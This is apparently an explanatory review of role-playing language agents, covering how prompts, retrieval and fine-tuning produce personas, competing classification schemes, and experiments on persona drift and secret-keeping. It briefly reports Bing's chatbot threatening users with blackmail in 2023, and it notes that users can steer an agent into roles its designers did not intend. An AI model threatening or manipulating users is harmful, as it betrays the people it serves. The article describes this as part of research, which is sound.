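# Role-playing language agents: how language models take on personas, and what makes those personas believable and faithful

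## Role-playing language agents and the idea of a persona

A role-playing language agent is a language model set up to speak or act as a particular person or type of person. Its persona is the description or data that specifies who that is. A persona can be a single sentence, a whole novel or a file of someone's past survey answers. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, groups personas into those that represent a group, a well-known character or a private individual. Its example of a group persona is "You are a mathematician."

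People use these agents for different purposes. Companion apps let users talk to an invented friend or a favourite character. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 industry count of over 25 million monthly users for one such app, Character.AI. Game studios can use the agents to voice non-player characters. In medical teaching, a model can play a patient so that students can practise diagnosis. Social scientists give questionnaires to simulated respondents, hoping to learn how real ones would answer. Some researchers use one real person's data to build a digital twin, which is meant to answer as that person would.

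### From a line of text to a character

A language model continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), to every token that might come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of human writing, so a likely continuation is roughly what a reader of such writing would expect.

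*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), the main source of the role-play account of chatbots, explains how a developer turns a language model into something people can talk to in two steps. The developer wraps the model in a program that alternates between the user's text and the model's. The developer also puts text before the conversation, hidden from the user, that introduces the speaker whose lines the model will supply and may be followed by sample dialogue. In current products, this hidden text is the system prompt.

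Suppose the system prompt reads "You are a 35-year-old chef from Paris", and the user asks, "What did you do last night?" Without the system prompt, a commercial chatbot would probably reply that it is an AI and did not do anything last night. With it, the most likely continuation is something about a full dining room and the last metro home, because writing about such a person tends to continue that way. The prompt changes the text on which every later word depends, not the network itself. The persona is part of w₁ … wₙ at each step, so it affects vocabulary, opinions and gaps in knowledge as well as the stated job. The effect builds because each reply also becomes part of the sequence. Once a reply mentions a sous-chef who quit in March, later replies have to fit that detail.

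The same mechanism makes a short persona hard to maintain. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks ChatGPT to answer elegantly as a British nobleman. ChatGPT adopts the style at once but tends to fall out of character over many turns or when the scene changes. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this sort of drift to the growing conversation, which adds to the brief description at the start and can eventually override it. A user can therefore steer the agent, deliberately or accidentally, into a role its designers didn't intend.

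Before release, developers put most models through post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant with a default character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat that assistant as one of many characters the model can produce, so the chef, like any new persona, has to displace it. People who write persona prompts seem to know this. The prompt in *MetaPersona* (2026) for a simulated software developer taking a survey forbids mentioning being an AI or trying to be "balanced, correct, or neutral".

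### One character, or many held open

Shanahan and colleagues begin with a simple view in which the agent plays a single character, described by the prompt and the conversation so far. This view can explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and told others it loved them in February 2023. The training text is full of love triangles and science fiction in which machines turn on people. On the role-play account, when a conversation began to resemble one of those stories, the chatbot continued it accordingly rather than revealing a hidden personality.

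A language model playing a character is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because the prompt leaves much of the character open. "A 35-year-old chef from Paris" could describe a bistro owner in debt, a hotel pastry cook, or a woman from Dakar who moved at twenty. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the agent as maintaining, at any point, a distribution of characters compatible with the text so far, which each new sentence narrows. They call this a superposition of simulacra, a simulacrum being a simulated character. In an overview of his work, Shanahan acknowledges that the idea draws heavily on "Simulators", a long blog post by the pseudonymous writer Janus.

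Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that agrees to "think of" an object has, in the ordinary set-up, picked nothing. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. Similarly, the chef may say she trained in Lyon, then say she trained in her uncle's kitchen when the reply is regenerated.

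Researchers have since run versions of this game as experiments. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, had 17 models "think of" a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each number. If a model had settled on a number and answered honestly, its ten chances of a "yes" would have to add up to 1:

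P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | 10) = 1

Eleven of the models denied practically every number, so their sums were below 0.05. Three models had sums near 1, but for at least one of them, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, this looks like luck, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and almost zero when it was 1 to 40.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a model cannot reliably keep a secret if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. If the conversation so far fits two secret words, and a guess should get a different reply for each, the model still has the same distribution of replies in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. In their tests, a model hosted Hangman or played a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. They asked for the secret in one branch,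 and in the others asked about five candidates that all fitted the evidence. Ordinary chat models kept to exactly one secret in 2% to 26% of runs. A medical student questioning such a patient may therefore be trying to diagnose an illness that the model has not yet settled on.

When the program carried a private notepad over from turn to turn, one model reached 100% at Hangman, though a smaller model playing the patient never exceeded 20%. Shanahan and colleagues had anticipated this remedy in a footnote. The character therefore stays undecided because the agent has no private record, not because of a permanent limit of language models. For persona writers, this means that details stated in the persona or a stored memory stay available at every turn, while any other detail remains open until the agent says it.

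The account also overstates a little how well the narrowing works, because it assumes that each answer fits all the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about an object it was supposed to have in mind, such as whether it was heavier than a cat or longer than a door. GPT-4o finished only 13.5% of these games without contradicting itself, and the smaller GPT-4o mini finished none. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well stay consistent for longer, but one should still expect a model playing a chef to give two different home towns in a long enough conversation.

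### What the vocabulary commits one to

Describing a model as role-playing lets one use ordinary psychological words about a character without applying them to the model. One can say that the chef resents food critics, and predict from this how she will answer a question about a bad review, without claiming that the model resents anyone. Shanahan and colleagues discuss the case of false statements. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. It is playing someone well informed as of 2018, who would say this in good faith. Other false statements are made up, or come from a character who is lying. Regenerating the reply helps to tell these cases apart, because made-up answers vary widely between attempts while a good-faith error stays the same. A liar's story may also be stable, but it should change with what each listener already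 knows.

Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to a character or a set of characters, but they deny that the underlying model has a true voice of its own behind the roles it plays. They also warn against being reassured by the term "role-play", since an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while only playing a character who would.

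It is less certain how far this applies to the chatbots people use. The 2023 paper covers models before post-training and describes the effect of further training on its metaphor as unclear. Marks and colleagues extend a similar picture to finished assistants but say they are unsure how complete it is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the picture some support for personas set by a prompt. It found that a system prompt got a model to answer every identity question as a historical figure, with little change in how the model internally marked statements as true or false.

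Philosophers disagree about what the characters are. Jonathan Birch considers the lasting companion that a user seems to meet an illusion, partly because machines in different cities may process successive turns of one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character arises in the exchange between user and model rather than in the machines. They argue that it may count as having a mind if crediting it with beliefs and desires is the only efficient way to predict the conversation. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the simpler position that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. Dung and Thormann (2026) complain, with some justification, that researchers use role-play terms in many, possibly contradictory, senses. Most research on personas can proceed without settling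 these questions because it measures the text the model produces.

### The chef's vegetables

A reader might want at least three things from that text, and it can easily provide some without the others. For example, a user might ask the chef where she buys her vegetables.

She might answer, "I am a chef in Paris. I buy vegetables for my restaurant. Fresh vegetables are important to a chef." This answer has persona consistency because it doesn't conflict with the description the model received, but it is so flat that hardly anyone would take it for a person talking.

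Or she might say, "Les Halles, four in the morning, on my grandfather's bicycle. The old porters still hide the good leeks for me." Many readers would accept this woman as a Paris chef, which is what believability means. But the wholesale market moved from Les Halles to Rungis, outside the city, in 1969, about two decades before she was born. The persona doesn't mention markets, so checking her words against it would not reveal the mistake. Believability also depends on who is reading, since a cook from Paris would notice the mistake immediately.

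In an invented survey, 60% of Parisian chefs have their vegetables delivered by a wholesaler, 25% drive to Rungis and 15% buy from farms. An agent playing a Parisian chef says, "They come on a van. I send the order after service and it's at the door by six." This matches the most common answer in the survey. Fidelity means matching the real person or group in this way, but one matching answer is weak evidence of fidelity to a group. Over a hundred separate runs, about sixty answers should mention delivery, and an agent that mentioned it every time would leave out the 40% of chefs who get their vegetables another way. An answer can also be faithful to the survey while breaking character, as in "As an AI I don't buy vegetables, but most Paris chefs have theirs delivered."

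Researchers often ask a model for one of these qualities when they want another. *HACHIMI* (2026) instructs simulated school pupils to stay fully in character and keep their answers consistent with the persona, but then tests fidelity by comparing their average answers with those of real pupils. One method in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) has a model expand four facts about a person (sex, age, education and income) into a short biography, with hobbies and a most memorable experience, so that "a reader feels meeting a genuine person". The added details may well make the person more believable, but they come from the model rather than from survey participants, so they could as easily move the answers away from those of the real group as towards them.

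The problem is sharper when a persona stands in for one individual. A prompt in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) instructs the model to choose the response most consistent with the evidence about that person when it is uncertain. This is a sensible rule for guessing, but people are not always consistent with their records, and only the person's actual answer to the same question can show whether the guess was right.

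## Ways of classifying role-playing agents

Researchers have proposed at least six ways of classifying role-playing language agents. The schemes share much of their vocabulary, especially the word "persona", but use different criteria, so surveys can put the same agent in different categories. Three of the surveys have first authors named Chen (Jiangjie, Nuo and Chaoran).

*From Persona to Personalization*, by Jiangjie Chen and colleagues, mentions a personal philosophy tutor that speaks as Socrates, an example that helps illustrate the differences. Suppose the tutor's system prompt tells the model to be Socrates and includes passages from Plato's dialogues. The program also keeps notes on its student, Maya, who is taking her first ethics course and tends to give up when a question has no clear answer. She types to the tutor on her phone.

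### Whose persona it is

The three kinds of persona that Jiangjie Chen's team distinguish differ mainly in the data they need. A demographic persona represents a group, such as baseball enthusiasts. The model has already learned what it needs in pretraining, so a one-line prompt is usually enough, though the team acknowledge that the result is a statistical stereotype. A character persona needs descriptions of one figure (name, background, relationships, personality) and samples of how the figure talks and acts. Developers extract the samples from novels and scripts, get a stronger model to write them, or pay people to play the part. An individualized persona uses a private person's profile, a record of that person's chats and choices, and background knowledge of the relevant field. The agent has to keep adapting as new data arrives.

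Jiangjie Chen's team use the Socrates tutor as an example because it combines all three. It draws on the general idea of an ancient Greek philosopher, on Socrates in particular, and on what it learns from its student. Maya's notes give the model information about the person it is speaking to, while the rest of the material, including the passages from Plato, is about the character it plays.

Chen and colleagues use "individualized persona" for both digital clones and personal assistants, arguing that a system which captures someone's preferences and behaviour is in effect playing that person. This is partly right, since a model recommending a film to Maya and a digital twin of Maya both have to predict what she would choose. But one can know a friend's taste without impersonating her. If someone asks Maya's twin whether it enjoyed the lecture on Plato, it should say what Maya would say, perhaps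 that she got lost halfway. The tutor should answer as Socrates, while taking into account that she got lost.

The two also need different tests. A researcher can compare the twin's answers with Maya's own. That comparison would be pointless for the tutor, and it would make more sense to test whether Maya learns anything. An agent could do well on one test and badly on the other with the same data, so a result about "individualized personas" means little unless the reader knows which kind of agent the researchers built.

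The term "demographic persona" has a milder version of this problem. It covers a simulated voter in an opinion study, but also the agents in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several agents take on specialised jobs and write software together. MetaGPT's engineer role is there to improve the code, so the agent doesn't need to hold the opinions of real engineers. The category also includes personality types and even "a bad person", a prompt that made models' output more toxic, so "demographic" has a much looser meaning here than usual.

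Character personas include both fictional characters, such as Hermione Granger, and historical figures, such as Socrates. Readers can answer most questions about Hermione from the novels. But Socrates left no writings, and Plato, Xenophon and Aristophanes describe him rather differently. An agent built from Plato's dialogues could copy Plato's character extremely well, but nobody would know how closely it resembled the historical Socrates.

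### The model's persona or the user's

Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, distinguish role-playing from personalization by who has the persona, a difference that the term "individualized" blurs. In role-playing the model takes on a persona, while in personalization it adapts to the user's. Their role-playing examples include software teams, game characters, simulated doctors, and model judges that evaluate a text as a critic or a member of the public would. Their personalization examples come from recommendation, search, education, health care and dialogue. They also note that researchers on role-playing mostly study whether a role improves task performance, while those on personalization study whether the user is satisfied.

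The tutor's Socrates prompt then counts as role-playing, and Maya's notes count as personalization. Tseng and colleagues say that both can be goals in the same scenario, but they discuss Socratic teaching only under personalized education. This is reasonable, because a program can teach by asking questions without claiming to be Socrates. Maya's tutor could probably teach about as well without the Socrates persona.

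Digital twins are harder to classify by whose persona is involved. If Maya has a twin that answers routine email in her name, the persona describes her as the user, but the model also speaks as her. It seems better to ask separately whether the model speaks as the person described and whether that person is the user. Both are true of Maya's twin. A model simulating a voter speaks as the person described, but that person isn't the user. The notes in the tutor's memory describe the user, but the tutor doesn't speak as her.

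*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its screen, makes a similar split. It keeps personalization but pairs it with simulation, in which personas stand in for human participants in product tests and studies of collective behaviour. This split suits research on users, but it has no obvious place for Socrates, who is not a proxy for any participant, or for the millions of characters on companion apps.

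### How detailed the portrait is

Nuo Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Oscars of AI Theater*, classify role-playing agents by how detailed their data is. Persona-based role-play uses coarse information. One example in the paper is a record of a woman in Beijing, born in the 1990s, whose star sign is Aquarius. Character-based role-play adds background specific to one figure, such as relationships, scenes and states of mind. The division partly follows the history of the field. Earlier language models could do little more than stay consistent with a short profile, and the datasets of the time contained little more than such profiles.

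Persona-Chat is a collection of about 10,000 dialogues in which crowdworkers took on short profiles. One profile describes someone who likes role-playing games, has a doctor for a mother and is not sociable. Nuo Chen's team use the collection as their standard example of coarse data and classify it with personas that display the characteristics of groups, while Jiangjie Chen's team list it under individualized personas. Both classifications are defensible, since the profile describes one person in terms that would fit thousands. The teams disagree in the same way about LiveChat, which has 1.3 million exchanges from 351 hosts of live video streams.

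Jiangjie Chen's team call their three types progressive, with more personalized data at each level. But more personalized data is not always richer. A dataset may hold five sentences about a private individual, while developers have seven novels to draw on for Hermione.

The distinction between coarse and fine is also a matter of degree, since Chen and colleagues describe persona-based role-play as a subset of character-based role-play. Their overview of datasets records whether each one covers scenes, attributes, relationships and changes over time. ChatHaruhi, a dataset of 32 fictional characters, counts as character-based but, like Persona-Chat, is listed as covering only attributes. The practical difference between the two is probably that ChatHaruhi's characters come from published stories.

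Personas based on famous names are also hard to classify. "You are Socrates" contains less information than the record of the woman in Beijing, yet the model can fill in a great deal from pretraining. The persona is about as coarse as possible if judged by the data in the prompt, but it may be quite detailed if judged by the model's output. Classifying personas by their datasets works well enough when developers train a model on those datasets, but it is of little use for prompts of this kind.

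A more detailed persona also brings stricter rules about what the character may know. Jiangjie Chen's team give the example of a model that writes computer code while playing Socrates, which researchers call character hallucination. This is a problem for Maya, whose ethics course includes Kant, because Socrates lived long before him. A useful tutor would explain Kant anyway, but an evaluation that judged the tutor purely as a character would count even a good explanation as a mistake. Nuo Chen's team describe a similar conflict in an agent that plays the user's enemy, where being more helpful makes the performance worse.

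### Purpose, body and technique

In *Systematizing LLM Persona Design*, Sun and Wu (2025) first classify AI companions by whether they are for emotional connection or functional help, and by whether they are purely virtual or have a physical body. Among virtual agents, they class romantic companions, story characters and virtual idols as emotional, and workplace assistants, game characters and mental health support as functional.

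Sun and Wu classify on-screen agents along two clear dimensions, but they divide robots by market, into general home robots and robots for specialised care and education. Sony's robot dog Aibo, which people buy for company, therefore shares a category with Amazon's Astro, whose main uses are security and convenience. ElliQ, which tries to relieve loneliness in old people and also monitors their health, is in the specialised category. Some of the on-screen placements also look arbitrary. Sun and Wu say that game characters aim at a believable story, which makes them sound much closer to their story characters than to an office assistant.

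The tutor on Maya's phone is virtual and functional. If she starts talking to Socrates because she is lonely, the same software becomes an emotional companion. Classifying by purpose therefore describes a use as much as an agent. It is still useful because the risks change with the use. The main worry with a tutor is that it will get Kant wrong, while dependence is a bigger worry with a companion.

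The newest general survey, by Ye Wang and colleagues, classifies agents by technique and treats the techniques as stages in the field's development. The field began with rules and templates, moved on to language models that imitate a style, and has now reached what the survey calls cognitive simulation, which explicitly models personality, memory and motives. A tutor that only sounds like Socrates belongs to the style stage. It would move to cognitive simulation if the developer added a store of past conversations and a procedure for working out what Socrates would do next.

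This scheme is useful as a checklist for developers because it separates consistent language from sensible behaviour and lasting memory. It is less convincing as a classification. Ye Wang's team illustrate the earliest stage, rules and templates, with a much more sophisticated system, a 2021 neural network that took account of friendly and hostile relationships in *Dungeons & Dragons* dialogue. "Cognitive simulation" is also too strong a label, because an agent qualifies by having certain components, which does not show that it makes decisions the way the character would.

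*Beyond Static Responses* (2025) ranks uses of language models in social science research by how much agency the model has. At Level 0 the model is a general-purpose tool, and at Level 1 it holds a fixed role or persona across tasks. Both the tutor and a simulated voter would be at Level 1, so the scale separates role-playing from other uses of a model but does not distinguish one role-playing agent from another.

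### Attributes instead of types

An agent that keeps falling into several categories at once might be easier to describe with a list of attributes. Chaoran Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, compiled such a list (RPA stands for role-playing agent). They retrieved 1,676 papers from 2021 to 2024, but the list rests on the 122 that remained after screening. From these they drew six attributes that designers give to agents:

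- activity history
- beliefs and values
- demographic information
- psychological traits
- skills and expertise
- social relationships

They also found seven types of task. In two, researchers simulate individuals or a society for its own sake. The other five use simulation to study opinion dynamics, decision-making or psychology, to train teachers and learners, or to help writers with characters and readers. They use a separate grid to record whether the target is an individual or a group, and whether one agent acts alone or several interact.

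The Socrates tutor is easy to describe in these terms, because Socrates has beliefs, skills and relationships, and the task is educational. But Chen and colleagues would probably have left it out of their sample, since they excluded studies in which the agent mainly serves as a chatbot or a task-specific assistant. Their findings are therefore about agents in simulation research and may not apply to companion apps and tutors, which are what most people use.

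The list is most useful for linking a persona to its evaluation. Chaoran Chen's team recorded which measures researchers used most often for each attribute. For demographic information, the most common measures included internal consistency and agreement with human behaviour or other outside evidence, which is close to fidelity. For beliefs and values, the most common were psychological measures and measures of bias, fairness and ethics, but not comparison with people who hold those beliefs. The team based its guideline for choosing measures on these patterns, so the guideline is better at showing which measures are common than which are valid.

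| Question | Source | Categories | The Socrates tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose persona is it? | Jiangjie Chen and colleagues | Demographic, character, individualized | All three |
| Who has the persona? | Tseng and colleagues | The model (role-playing) or the user (personalization) | Both |
| Does the persona serve a user or stand in for a participant? | *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* | Personalization, simulation | Personalization, with no place for Socrates |
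| How detailed is the portrait? | Nuo Chen and colleagues | Persona-based, character-based | Character-based, but unclear if the prompt gives only a name |
| What is it for, and has it a body? | Sun and Wu | Emotional or functional, virtual or physical | Virtual and functional, until Maya wants company |
| How does it produce the character? | Ye Wang and colleagues | Templates, style imitation, cognitive simulation | Style imitation, or cognitive simulation if it models memory and motives |
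| How much agency has the model? | *Beyond Static Responses* | A scale from Level 0 upwards | Level 1 |
| What does the designer specify, and for what task? | Chaoran Chen and colleagues | Six agent attributes, seven task attributes | Several attributes, educational task, probably outside the sample |

Most of the disagreement comes from Maya's notes. Without them, hardly anyone would dispute that the tutor is a character persona that belongs to the model.

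### Where the character stands

These schemes mostly leave out narrative perspective, the standpoint from which a character speaks. For example, a museum guide to Jacques-Louis David's 1787 painting *The Death of Socrates* could describe the scene from outside, speak as David, or speak as someone in the picture, such as the man handing Socrates the cup of hemlock.

Each of these speakers knows different things. An outside narrator can point out that David painted Plato at the foot of the bed, although in Plato's own account he was absent because of illness. David can explain why he put Plato there. A Plato who speaks from inside the painting should remember the scene, even though the same memory would be an error for the historical Plato. What counts as an error therefore depends on the speaker's standpoint, and calling all of these speakers "character personas" would hide that difference.

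Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, include something close to standpoint among seven design choices for agents that represent the dead. The agent can present itself as the dead person, which they call reincarnation, or as a stand-in, which they call representation. The other choices are who made or authorised the agent, whether it was in use before the death, whether there are several versions, whether it goes on changing, whether it has a body, and whether it represents a human at all. Socrates would be an unauthorised ghost made by an unconnected third party, the kind they consider most likely for public figures. Maya's developer could also settle the problem of Kant by choosing between a fixed Socrates, whose knowledge ends in 399 BC, and an evolving one that can learn from the syllabus.

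Morris and Brubaker suggest several signs of reincarnation, including first-person pronouns, the present tense, the dead person's own name and claims to be alive. An agent can show some of these signs and not others. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his late father, Fred, that answers only with exact quotations from what Fred left behind, such as letters. Many of these quotations presumably use "I", but the chatbot is called Fredbot rather than Fred, and it makes up nothing new.

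Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, tested both forms with 16 bereaved people. Each texted for about 20 minutes with a version that spoke as the person they had lost, and for about as long with one that spoke about that person, much like a family archivist. GPT-4 wrote the replies and a researcher checked them. Participants liked the immediacy of the first-person version but feared relying on it too much, and they preferred the third-person version for engaging with memories. However, they often ignored the distinction and conversed with the third-person version too.

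The sample line "Jenny wants you to know that she misses you" may help explain this. It refers to Jenny in the third person but passes on a message from her in the present, as a medium would. An archivist could only report what Jenny once said or liked. The sample was small and replies took 60 to 90 seconds, so Manning and colleagues cannot show how common the reaction would be with a finished product. Even so, pronouns alone seem a poor way to classify standpoint. A better guide seems to be what the speaker claims to know and how it could know it.

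### Speaking for those who cannot testify

Some role-playing agents speak for beings that never used language. In October 2024 the University of Cambridge announced that visitors to its Museum of Zoology could chat with 13 specimens, including a dodo, a red panda and a preserved cockroach, by scanning a code next to each. The museum did this partly because it hoped to counter apathy about biodiversity loss. University of Cambridge Museums' *Exploring AI at the Museum of Zoology* (2025) describes the agents as "first-person simulations". Although the cockroach speaks as a participant in its own story, it is closer in substance to an outside narrator, because everything it can say about cockroaches comes from humans.

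The usual categories fit such agents badly. The specimen is an individual, but most of the model's information is about the species. There is no dialogue to imitate, and the cockroach cannot answer a questionnaire. Morris and Brubaker allow for non-human ghosts, though they mainly have pets and service animals in mind.

Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024) use animal personas in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* to measure how much consideration language models give to animals. They combined 24 requests, such as whether it is okay to eat a given animal, with 17 animals and eight perspectives, producing 3,264 answers each from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. One perspective had the model answer as the animal itself. The others were the model's default, five ethical outlooks and public opinion. GPT-4 also served as the judge. Taking the animal's perspective, it scored each answer from 0 to 100 for truthfulness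 about how people treat the animal and, separately, for consideration of the animal's own perspective.

When asked whether it is okay to experiment on dogs, for example, GPT-4 replied by default that the issue is complex and opinions vary. The judge gave this answer 85 for truthfulness but 50 for consideration, because it did not mention the dog's pain, fear or stress. When GPT-4 answered from the standpoint of public opinion, its average score for consideration was 92 for dogs and 23 for shrimps.

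That gap plausibly reflects human attitudes, but it is much less clear that the judge's scores reflect what matters to a shrimp. The top of the scale is defined as the animal's own view, but in practice a language model estimates that view and scores answers against it, including answers from a model playing the same animal. The judge mostly gave an answer the same score in repeated runs, which is evidence that it is consistent but not that it is accurate. Ghose and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and say that the accuracy of such perspectives needs substantial validation.

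They add that people who study animal minds also judge from a human perspective. This is true, but those people have some evidence. A researcher can let a hen choose between two kinds of floor, or measure how heavy a door she will push to reach a nest. Comparing the statements of an agent playing a hen with choices like these could test at least some of its claims, but an agent playing a dodo can't be tested this way because dodos are extinct.

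An agent can be convincing without any such check. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a research review, found ten studies in which children strongly attributed human qualities to characters that looked nothing like people, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon. The reviewers explain this by the way the characters responded and kept up a coherent conversation. One can check what the lagoon agent says about its water and birds, but a lagoon has no known point of view, so the agent's opinions have to come from the developer or the model's training text.

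## How a language model takes on a persona

Suppose a museum wants visitors to be able to talk to Charles Darwin as he was in 1882, the last year of his life. A visitor asks why children resemble their parents. Darwin's theory was that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these collect in the reproductive organs. He knew nothing about DNA, but a large language model's training text covers both gemmules and DNA many times.

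The museum's developer can describe Darwin in a prompt, have a program look up passages from his books and letters, or train the model further on answers written in his style. Developers can combine these methods, but each acts on the model differently and has its own weaknesses.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

A prompt only adds text to the model's input. The model converts each token of that input into a long list of numbers, called its activations, and recalculates the list in each of its layers. A large model has dozens of layers, and in every one, a mechanism called attention lets a token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens. By the end of the visitor's question, the activations that determine the next word therefore carry information about "Darwin" and "1882". The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same, so one copy of a model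 can be Darwin for one visitor and a Paris chef for another.

Retrieval also doesn't change the model's weights. The developer stores the character's writings or past lines in short pieces. For each question, a program finds the pieces closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. For the question about children, it might find Darwin's account of gemmules. According to *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026), some systems separate what the character knows from how the character speaks.

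Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same question produces different activations from the start. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on 300 questions and answers per character, using another model to write the answers in character. Llama 3.3 70B already identified itself as the character with a prompt alone, so the difference showed in its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model judge scored how well these answers fit the character, giving 59 out of 100 with the prompt alone and 87 after fine-tuning.

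Better imitation of a voice does not guarantee better role-play overall. *Character-R1* (2026) reports results on CharacterBench, a test that covers memory, knowledge, emotion and believability, among other things. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered one small model's average score from 3.73 to 3.59 and raised another's only from 3.68 to 3.71. A fine-tuned character is also hard to revise. If the museum later wanted the young Darwin of the *Beagle* voyage, the developer would probably have to train the model again.

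Developers can also train a model to make better use of retrieval. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 80,000 dialogues from more than a thousand characters. During training, each prompt included some of the character's earlier lines. Users can then create a new character by uploading a small collection of dialogue, without further training.

### Knowing too much

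None of these methods removes what the model already knows. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 characters from four series of novels, each placed at a particular moment in the story. For example, an interviewer asks a first-year Harry Potter how he felt when he took a flying car to Hogwarts. That happens at the start of his second year, so he should not know about it.

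GPT-4o was prompted not to mention anything later than the character's current point in the story, but it complied on only 46% of questions about future events. It answered 90% of questions correctly when they concerned an event the character had witnessed. Adding plain retrieval lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on future events from 46.5% to 33.5%, presumably because the search fetched passages that the character should not have known. Restricting the search to earlier passages raised the score only to 50%, since the model had already learned the plots in training.

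A separate checking step worked much better. Before the character answered, the same model had to identify the book and chapter in which the event happened. If the event was in the character's future, the program added a warning to the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose to 94.5%, so it could usually date the event but often failed to use that knowledge while speaking as the character. However, accuracy on events the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%. These are 2024 models and newer ones may do better, but a museum could sensibly use the same kind of check to stop a Darwin character from talking about DNA.

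Ahn and colleagues did not test fine-tuned characters, because their questions involved 219 different moments and training a model for each would have been impractical.

Retrieval also causes problems when the record contains nothing relevant to the question. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) describes agents that overuse irrelevant passages or give uninformative answers in this situation. For example, an agent playing Darwin might be asked whether he enjoys parties and reply by describing the social habits of ants.

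### Drift and the return of the assistant

A persona may fade over a long conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds, playing characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. As the conversations went on, the models kept less closely to their characters' knowledge and style and made more out-of-character remarks, even though every conversation fitted within the model's input limit. Their answers to a personality test also moved towards those they gave with no persona.

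The decline was steeper when users asked the character for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed it about itself. The steeper decline probably applies to Maya's Socrates, since its conversations are mostly coursework.

More recent models drift too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Model judges rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 54, and the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method used another model to spot which symptoms had faded and write an instruction about them. It slowed the decline by 87%, though the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. The study had no human conversations for comparison,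 and a real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation moved on, though it is hard to explain a drop of almost three quarters that way.

A persona may weaken as the conversation grows, partly because the model attends to it less. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because a persona can also vanish abruptly.

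In February 2026, "Paul", a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by treating Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the failure to the software around the model, which put the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out on later turns. The model could still see the earlier conversation. Fraile Navarro recreated this setup in sessions that included 1 to 15 automated status checks. At least one sign of failure appeared in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona in the system prompt, and in none of 20 with it. More checks did not make failure more likely. However, after a conversation with a human that included many details about Paul, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions even without the system prompt.

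The loss could also go unnoticed. When the user didn't address Paul by name, all ten agents seemed to behave normally but said they were Claude when asked. Fraile Navarro distinguishes a persona that is represented in the text from one that is enacted, meaning that the agent uses "I" for it. The experiments cover one persona on one model, but they show that a persona can be represented without being enacted.

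The assistant character that such agents return to also drifts. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted copies of long coding sessions with questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" In a fresh chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after a real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

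### Finding the default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions. They used a model to remove answers that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself.

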